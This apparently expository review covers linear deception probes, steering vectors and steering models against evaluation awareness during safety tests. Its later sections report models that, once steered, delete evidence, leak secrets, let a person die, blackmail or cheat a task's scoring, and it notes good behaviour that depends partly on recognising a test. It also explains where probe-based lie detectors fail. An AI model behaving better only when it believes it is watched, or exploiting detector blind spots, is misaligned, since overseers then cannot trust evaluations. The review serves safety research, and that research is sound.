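Jayabahu used a simple game to show how a truth probe can seem to show that a model no longer represents the truth. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the correct bit and rivals the opposite one.

| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
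|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest. The label for the secret bit always equals the label for the expected answer, so training on either gives the same w and b. Nothing in the training data determines which of the two the probe measures, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

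On rival trials, the secret bit and the expected answer are opposites. Let A be the probe's AUROC for the secret bit, which is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0. Using the expected answer as the label swaps the two groups but leaves the scores unchanged, so the AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − A, whatever the model has learned.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer and 0.006 for the secret bit. The low score could be mistaken for a sign that the model had hidden the truth, but a new probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret bit.

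The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The new probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the information was there, and a score near zero was no evidence that the model had erased it.

High accuracy on honest examples doesn't show what a probe measures either. For one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, two probes each labelled every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the secret bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

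Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem in probes that other researchers had proposed as real detectors. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared the false answers with the model's normal ones. A probe could pass this test by detecting the character's prompt, so they also placed both answers after that prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for ranking correct answers above false ones.

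| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

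The second and third rows are probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The low scores in the last column suggest that probes often fail to distinguish true answers from answers that follow the prompt's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe to avoid this. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by their factual correctness. On those examples, the answer labelled true was the one that disobeyed the instruction.

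Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because its training data was designed for that problem. The gain with the character prompt is better evidence, but other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Absent, nonlinear or the wrong feature

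A probe that fails on a new kind of lie may have learned the wrong feature. It is also possible that the activations don't contain the relevant information, or contain it in a form that no linear probe can read. If the researcher has labelled examples of the new lies, retraining the probe on them can help tell these explanations apart.

If a new linear probe trained on those examples works on held-out ones, the information was linearly available and the old probe had learned the wrong feature or mixture of features. This fits both Jayabahu's secret bit and the sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' experiments. If only a nonlinear probe works, the information is present but encoded nonlinearly, like disc colour in OthelloGPT, although the probe may be computing part of the answer itself.

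In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, information became linearly readable as it moved through the model. Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths, under a rule that tested whether the first queue was longer in some trials and shorter in others. As with disc colour, no weighted sum of the lengths and the rule gives the answer. A linear probe was at chance through layer 16, then reached 1.000 in later layers. The prompt contained everything needed to infer the bit, so the probe's failure in the earlier layers didn't mean that the information was missing.

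If both linear and nonlinear probes fail, the information is more likely to be absent, but only at the layer and token tested. Luikham found almost no signal of spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt (an AUROC of 0.604), but a strong signal once the model was answering. The model may not have selected a deceptive answer before it began to write, but we can't tell without a nonlinear probe at the earlier token. When a model gives a false answer by mistake, it may have no representation of the truth for any probe to find.

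Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that probes pick up the wrong features. Better training data can fix this, but a developer has to know which features to separate, and may have no labelled examples of the lies that matter most.

### Probes in persona coordinates

Another remedy is to restrict what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. They then gave a probe only the activations' coordinates along those directions, so that it could fit fewer quirks of the training data. This improved transfer between most pairs of the five deception datasets, though it sometimes reduced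 performance on the training dataset. Results on an 8B model were broadly similar.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on larger models with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models had produced themselves. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the difference between the original deceptive and honest characters had an AUROC of 0.148 for these lies at the benchmark's standard layer, where chance is 0.5. Adding characters who deny what they know helped, but mostly because the new direction detected phrases such as "I do not know". When the lies and the honest denials were the same sentence, none of the main persona directions at Llama's middle layer scored outside the range of random directions.

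A more successful method compared questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. The same denial followed every question, so its wording couldn't reveal whether it was a lie. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

With a threshold strict enough to allow false alarms on only 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are lies. A detector with those rates would catch 47 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. Developers could still use it to choose which answers to check more closely. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use probes this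 way, as a first filter that takes less compute than the classifier that follows it.

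## Changing behaviour by adding a steering vector

A probe only reads an activation h, whereas steering changes it to h + αv. If concepts were exactly directions and the rest of the network were linear, doubling α would double the effect, the effects of two vectors would add up, and the same vector would work equally well on every prompt. Calculus implies that the first two hold approximately for small steps. It doesn't imply the third, and experiments show that a vector's effect often differs between prompts.

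### Building the vector

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To build a vector for impatience, a researcher could run the model on questions like this twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. The researcher records the activation at that letter in one layer, then averages the differences over a few hundred questions to get the difference-in-means vector v. Many papers call this method contrastive activation addition.

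If the impatient answer is (A) in half the questions and (B) in the rest, the difference between the letters should average out. With α = 1, adding v to the patient activations moves their average exactly onto the average of the impatient activations.

### Why small steps look linear

Let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the steered activation to the scores for the next token. If f is smooth, then for small α

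f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv,

where J is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at h. The effect αJv is proportional to α. For a second vector u with strength β, the approximation gives αJv + βJu, so the effects add. The error grows roughly with the square of the step, which means that halving α cuts the error to about a quarter.

This argument also works for a random vector, so v doesn't have to represent a concept. The same vector can have different effects on two prompts, because J depends on h.

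With larger steps, linearity can fail even in a single neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1) and the activation is (x, y) = (0, 0), so its output is 0. Raising x by 1 changes nothing, but raising it by 2 gives an output of 1, so the effect isn't proportional. Raising y by 1 also changes nothing, but raising both x and y by 1 gives 1, so the effects don't add. On another prompt, where the activation is (1, 0), raising x by 1 is enough to give 1, so the effect also depends on the prompt. A real model has many neurons, and their kinks may partly average out, but whether they do has to be measured. Braun leaves how to combine steering vectors to future work.

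### Why strong steering saturates

Normalisation sets another limit. If v is a unit vector orthogonal to h, and h has length r, then the steered activation h + αv has length √(r² + α²). When the next layer rescales it to length 1, its component along v is α/√(r² + α²) and its component along h is r/√(r² + α²).

| Strength α | Part along v | Part along h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| r | 0.71 | 0.71 |
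| 3r | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10r | 0.995 | 0.10 |

When the steering strength α is small, the part along v is close to α/r, so it grows in proportion to α. But tripling α from r to 3r raises that part by only a third, and it cuts the part that carries information about the prompt by more than half.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as α grows, steering a standard transformer at every position makes its next-token scores approach those it would compute from the normalised v alone. Each later layer normalises its input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

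They also explain why particular words come and go as α increases. Ignore normalisation and steer at the last layer. Each token's score then changes by α × m, where m is the dot product of v with that token's unembedding vector. Suppose we steer towards joy, and only three tokens are possible: "the" with m = 0, "glad" with m = 1 and "ecstatic" with m = 2. If their probabilities start at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the softmax gives:

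| α | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

As α grows, the probability of "glad" rises and then falls. A token gains probability only while its m is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by probability, and that average rises with α. Eventually, only the token with the largest m is still gaining. The combined probability of the joy words follows an S-shaped curve.

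Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove these patterns for an idealised model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept, then test them on eleven real language models. Most of the tokens they tracked rose and fell in probability. The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except in some cases where the most likely token became a punctuation mark and the text degenerated.

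Their result on how steering damages performance may be the most useful in practice. Near α = 0, the model's average loss on ordinary text rises with α², because training has already brought the loss to a minimum and no first-order term remains. Halving a small α therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter but the intended effect only to about half. They found the predicted U-shape around zero in all the models they tested, and a plateau at large strengths, where the output stops depending on the prompt.

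The best strength also depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes steering a model into another language, reports that a difference-in-means vector needed a strength of only 1 in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but worked best at 5 around layer 20. Strong steering severely damaged coherence in early layers but not in late ones.

### Some prompts move the wrong way

Early reports of successful steering mostly gave averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering traits such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each prompt, they measured the score of the answer showing the trait minus the score of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5,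 then fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability.

In several datasets, nearly half of the prompts had a negative slope, so adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. Part of the variation came from which letter labelled the intended answer. Some vectors worked better when it was (A) and others when it was (B), although the training data contained both equally often. Balancing the data removes the letter from the average difference, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to v in both cases.

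Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well with the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This limits their usefulness for safety, because developers would often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

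They point out that success on prompts like the training prompts is evidence only of local linearity, which any smooth function has in a small enough neighbourhood. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that the same direction works globally, so new kinds of prompts test it better.

### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer, using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind. As in the earlier study, steering moved the model's behaviour the wrong way on about a third of all test prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

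One predictor was how well the training differences agreed, measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. For example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which is less than half as long as either and has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. In Braun's most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had equal lengths, the average cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even in the most steerable datasets a typical difference would point about 60 degrees away from the vector.

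The other predictor was how well the two groups of training activations separated along v. Braun projected the activations onto v and compared the gap between the groups' averages with the spread within each group. When the groups were well separated, steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way.

Vector length may explain part of the link with effect size. Braun added each vector at its full length, and cancellation had made the vectors for hard behaviours shorter, so adding them changed the model's activations less. But for small steps, a vector's length doesn't affect which way a prompt moves, so length can't easily explain the link with prompts that moved the wrong way.

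Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models, with 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best one was a signal-to-noise ratio:

|v|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in steerability across combinations of dataset and layer. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation only to 0.74. Agreement among the training differences predicted steerability nearly as well, but the number of dimensions they occupied predicted little.

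To find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, they made artificial activations from a dictionary of overlapping features, as in superposition. One known direction, v₀, distinguished the positive examples from the negative ones, and a few other features, chosen at random, added noise. They computed a difference-in-means vector and measured its cosine with v₀. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise features and almost none with the largest overlap between features. The ratio therefore seems to predict steering success because it indicates how close the computed vector is to the true direction.

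In the artificial data, separation was poor whenever noise hid the feature's direction, even though the feature was perfectly linear. This complicates Braun's interpretation that hard-to-steer behaviours are represented nonlinearly. More examples would help with noise of that kind, but a shortage of examples is probably not the main problem in Braun's data, where for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. A behaviour could also be a mixture of several linear features, with different prompts activating different ones. The correlations are not enough to distinguish this from a curved representation.

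Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and neither showed that separation causes steerability. Still, the check takes little compute, and a developer can run it before steering. It would have to be repeated for each model. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models, but *Steering off Course* (2025) reports large differences between models for three other steering methods, each tested on up to 36 models.

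### Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it or training it further. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the target concept, was relevant to the user's request, and was fluent. The table gives changes from the unmodified 2-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

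| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning with few parameters (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts tested) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Learned steering that imitates prompts | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

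The difference-in-means vector added about a third as much of the concept as the prompt did, and reduced fluency far more. In the other languages it added just as much of the concept, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 for every single-layer method, and that may not be the best layer for this one. The vector needed only a few examples to reach most of its full effect.

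They then averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety. No form of activation steering, on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing more side effects. Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. This is compatible with the U-shaped loss curve, because a model can get worse at predicting text in general while improving on a particular benchmark.

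One reason for the gap may be that a steering vector shifts the activations equally at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a steering method to choose a strength for each token from its activation, and it did well against prompting in their own tests. In the table, where it is the fourth method, its outputs expressed the concept most strongly but lost more relevance than those from the prompt.

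The gap between steering and prompting also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that activation steering can match or beat prompting for the broadest behaviours, but falls well behind as the target becomes more detailed. This seems natural, since a single vector can strengthen a behaviour but has little room to encode conditions. These comparisons mostly concern behaviours that a model will adopt if asked, so they don't settle how steering compares when a model resists its instructions.

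### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that making a model more honest by adding a vector doesn't show that the model represents honesty with that vector, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

Their proof starts from the first-order approximation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, so that a small step along it doesn't change the output. Then

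J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many such vectors. If an activation has three coordinates and the later layers ignore the third, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.2. No amount of data on the model's outputs could tell us which one is "right".

The proof needs J to map some direction exactly to zero, and it must be the same direction on every prompt. A language model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so there may be no such direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J maps most directions close to zero. Their evidence is that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions in which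 activations vary are the same as those that affect the output. With one activation per prompt, the count also couldn't exceed 200 in any model. The argument also covers only small steps, because adding a large multiple of v₀ would lengthen the activation, and normalisation would then shrink everything else in it.

They tested the idea on those two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random unit vector orthogonal to it, and used classifiers to score the steered text. Scores for the original and altered vectors differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. They also compared the difference-in-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most.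 The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

Two vectors that do nothing would also get equal scores, so scores this close are meaningful only if both vectors change the trait substantially. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering reliably moved the traits in the intended direction. But in a test with several kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

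The altered vectors had similar effects on the five traits but quite different effects on the rest of the output. In another test, they made the added orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector v and measured how far the next-token scores moved. For truthfulness in Qwen, the orthogonal vector moved them by 118 units, slightly more than the 113 units from steering itself. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the scores further, with the orthogonal addition causing 0.67 to 0.73 times as much change in Qwen. But the random vector is about √2 times as far from v as the altered vector is, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from distance alone.

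Braun's thesis gives better evidence that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects on average. For the same behaviour, seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors whose pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. None was clearly best, and datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were usually easy to steer with the others. On individual prompts, though, the vectors' effects agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated.

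Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional", meaning that steering still works even if it doesn't reveal how the model stores a trait. Their logic seems right, despite the weaknesses in their experiments. A researcher could reply that a difference-in-means vector has support beyond the success of steering, because it is computed from activations that differ between honest and dishonest text. That difference is evidence about what the activations contain. Even then, Braun's cosine of 0.07 shows that a different prompt format can produce a nearly orthogonal vector for the same trait.

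## Steering models during safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in situations where it could do harm. The results are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes significant evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that a situation is a test, and notes that the models don't always put it into words. Evaluators can't detect unspoken awareness by reading a model's output, so some steer the model against it and check whether the behaviour changes.

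An evaluator who wants to know how a model would act outside a test needs a steering vector that removes the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else. This requirement is stricter than in ordinary steering, where a developer who wants polite answers, for example, needs only a vector that produces them.

### From a suppressed direction to a prediction about deployment

Let h be the activation that a request would produce in deployment, and h + a the activation that it produces in a test, where a is the change caused by the model recognising the test. The evaluator builds a vector v to represent this recognition, scales it by α and subtracts it, so the later layers receive h + a − αv. If αv equals a, they receive h, and the model should act as it would in deployment.

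The argument assumes that a affects behaviour. This could be false, since a model can notice a test and refuse for unrelated reasons. The argument also assumes that awareness lies along one direction, or a few, and that the direction is the same in a long scenario full of emails as in the short prompts used to find v. Subtracting a fixed αv works on every prompt only if a is about the same across prompts. Where awareness is weaker, the subtraction overshoots and gives an activation that might never occur in deployment. Finally, the evaluator assumes that a deployed model never thinks it is being tested. But a model could mistake a real situation for a test and behave well for that reason, and the steered test would then overstate the misbehaviour to expect.

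The vector must also represent only test awareness. Suppose a model refuses to delete evidence whenever its "ethics" coordinate is above 0.5, and its "test" coordinate has no effect. During a test its activation is (1, 0.8), with the test coordinate first. If an evaluator subtracts v = (1, 0.4), the activation becomes (0, 0.4) and the model deletes the evidence. This would suggest that the model had refused because it was aware of the test, when subtracting v changed its behavior only by lowering the ethics coordinate.

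Researchers can check the whole argument when they know how the model acts in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as if deployed. This shows the method can work, but the researchers had trained this habit into the model, and it has little to do with ethics.

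Steering can also fail to fully suppress evaluation awareness. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment. On 200 prompts with strong signs of being tests, steering changed the answer to "deployment" only 27% of the time on average. Rewriting the prompts to remove cues such as multiple-choice formatting changed it 48% of the time, and combining the two methods changed it 70.5% of the time. A changed answer doesn't show that the model would behave differently.

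### Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 vectors. Ten came from sparse autoencoder latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these latents had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training, and the researchers found the other six less systematically. Each of the remaining four vectors was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

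The researchers tested each vector separately, subtracting it at every token. They chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that didn't badly damage the text, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The main test used honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

| Test | Prompts | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
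|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 100 | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | – | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Most produced misaligned actions on none of the prompts or on 1–5% of them. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE vectors of the same length as the chosen SAE vectors. These reduced mentions of a test less and produced no misaligned actions.

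The honeypot result is the strongest of the three. A model that misbehaves on none of 50 prompts could still have a true misbehavior rate of almost 6%, by the usual 95% upper bound, so one or two bad actions in the sabotage test are weak evidence. With 100 prompts the bound is about 3%, well below the 8% in the honeypot test.

However, the random vectors were not a matched control for the four vectors made from prompt pairs, because Anthropic multiplied those four by a common constant, which left them with different lengths. In the card's most vivid example, an AI assistant at a company has been sharing proprietary techniques with students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unsteered model refused to delete it. When steered with one of the four vectors, "Testing vs. Conversation", the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any written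 reasoning about whether it should.

Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every natural action available, or may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. The second explanation has nothing to do with tests. The change could also mean that the unsteered model refused partly because it was aware of being tested, though it had not mentioned a test in this scenario.

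The researchers also ran longer audits, in which another model set up scenarios over several turns. At least two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random SAE vectors at equal strength. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

The researchers also looked for an effect of awareness without steering the model. Using 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, they checked whether four of the SAE latents were more active when the model behaved well. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance, which is some evidence that awareness has a small causal effect on behaviour.

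Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so this dependence needn't involve a plan to deceive anyone. Even when steered, the model never misbehaved more often than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. This is somewhat reassuring, but Claude Sonnet 4 may itself have been responding to signs of a test.

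### Later Claude models

Anthropic stopped training on honeypot-like prompts for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Steering still made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misalignment.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a steering result from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, and the model mentioned tests less often. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects on both measures. If awareness of being tested restrains the model, the vector that reduces awareness most should also increase misbehaviour most, as it did here. But the same pattern could appear if this vector disturbs the model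 more than the others do.

In *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, the blogger akulakov describes small but consistent increases in deception and in cooperation with misuse when Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was steered with three contrastive vectors. Anthropic then repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same vectors, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models. Opus 4.7 may depend more on recognising tests, or it may just be easier to disturb. An evaluator could help decide between these explanations by steering both models with random vectors and comparing the increases.

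### One vector can carry several concepts

A vector made from prompt pairs depends on both prompts in each pair, so subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector pushes the model towards a conversation as well as away from a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a poor fit for the honeypots, where the model receives automated instructions and isn't talking to a user.

The choice of prompt pairs can greatly change the effect of a steering vector. In a public experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, researchers built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would rate it. Steering towards the script made the model more violent and more Machiavellian in several tests, while steering towards the person generally had the opposite effect.

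But the prompts differed in what the grader rewarded as well as in who the grader was. The script checked for the correct answer, and the person judged overall quality. In a follow-up, another researcher wrote prompts for all four combinations: machine or human (M or H), rewarding correctness or quality (C or Q). The average activations give one direction for the evaluator and one for the criterion:

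evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

These two directions add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original experiment. The researcher removed each direction's projection on the other, then steered with what remained. In the table, each arrow runs from the result at a steering strength of −0.3 to the result at +0.3. Positive strengths steer towards the machine or towards correctness. Killing and leaking are the shares of runs in which the model let a person die or leaked company secrets, in two scenarios where it could do so. Power-seeking is a score out of 100, measured at +0.3; the unsteered model scored 19.

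| Vector | Killing | Leaking | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 42 |
| Criterion only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 13 |
| Random, same length | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 24 |

The criterion accounts for most of the effect on leaking, although it has nothing to do with who is grading. The two parts also move power-seeking in opposite directions. An evaluator who had tested only the original vector would have attributed all of its effects to automated grading.

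The random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. At the milder strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, both changed it by 16 points. The random vector lowered the rate where the original raised it, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. For killing, the original vector changed the rate by 34 points at the milder strengths and the random one by only 6. The evidence for a specific effect is therefore good for killing but poor for leaking, even though the model and vectors were the same. However, this comparison uses only one random vector, and testing several more might change the conclusion.

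Evaluation awareness seems to be a mixture too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind than with the second, under every steering condition tested. A vector that suppresses both could therefore raise or lower harmful compliance, depending on which kind a test usually provokes. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering changed compliance by different amounts and in different directions across models and tasks. Steering towards test awareness, for example, increased compliance with hypothetical harmful tasks.

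### Two readings of the emotion vectors

The same ambiguity affects vectors for emotions. In earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. The Claude Mythos Preview card uses this method to study misbehaviour. Steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions of the kind a coding agent might take, while steering with vectors for negative emotions made the model deliberate more and reduced such actions. In other cases, the "desperation" vector became more active as the model failed at a task and less active when it found a way to cheat the task's scoring.

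*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers two readings of these results. In the first, the model has states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. In the second, the model represents its situation, such as having few options left or being watched, and the emotion vectors pick up the part of that representation that people describe in emotional words. Desperation would then accompany cheating because both follow from being stuck.

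Peiris favours the second reading, partly because very different vectors had the same effect. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, but both made the model more careful. Steering towards desperation also increased cheating without making the text sound desperate. This is suggestive, but an internal state could change a model's choices without changing its tone. Peiris also finds it odd that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. That seems less odd if the model thought the proof was correct, since people are also pleased with wrong answers they believe are right.

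A test proposed in the note could use existing data. Anthropic analysed episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, but for these the card includes only SAE latents and text descriptions of the activations, not emotion readings. If the emotion vectors' activations did not change while the latents for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this behaviour. Desperation could still play a part in cheating, because cheating and concealment could have different causes.

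The card compares one latent, for unsafe and risky code, with the emotion vectors. Its cosine with the nearest ones is about 0.13. That is probably higher than chance would produce in a large model, but each emotion vector accounts for less than 2% of the latent's squared length. Peiris suggests computing the same cosines for the concealment latents. Low values would show that those latents point mostly in directions other than those of the emotion vectors.

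### Controls for awareness and general disturbance

Strong steering can damage a model enough to change any score, including a safety score. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* reports that removing a direction from all 48 layers cut the model's blackmail rate to 0%, but all fifteen outputs were gibberish. Evaluators therefore need to measure coherence separately from misbehaviour, and preferably skill on ordinary tasks as well, since a fluent model can still reason badly.

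Different controls rule out different explanations of a rise in misbehaviour:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Vectors for unrelated subjects, built from prompt pairs and scaled to the same length | Any push along a meaningful direction has the effect |
| Vectors for related ideas, such as fiction, human company or ethics | The vector contains another concept that has the effect |
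| The same vector with its sign reversed | A push either way along this line has the effect |

Steering vectors for unrelated subjects are a harder test than random vectors because a random vector may lie mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers. Matching the vectors' lengths doesn't solve this. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a step of length 5 is half a standard deviation along the first and five along the second. A fairer comparison would also match how much each vector changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, then measure which one changes misbehaviour more.

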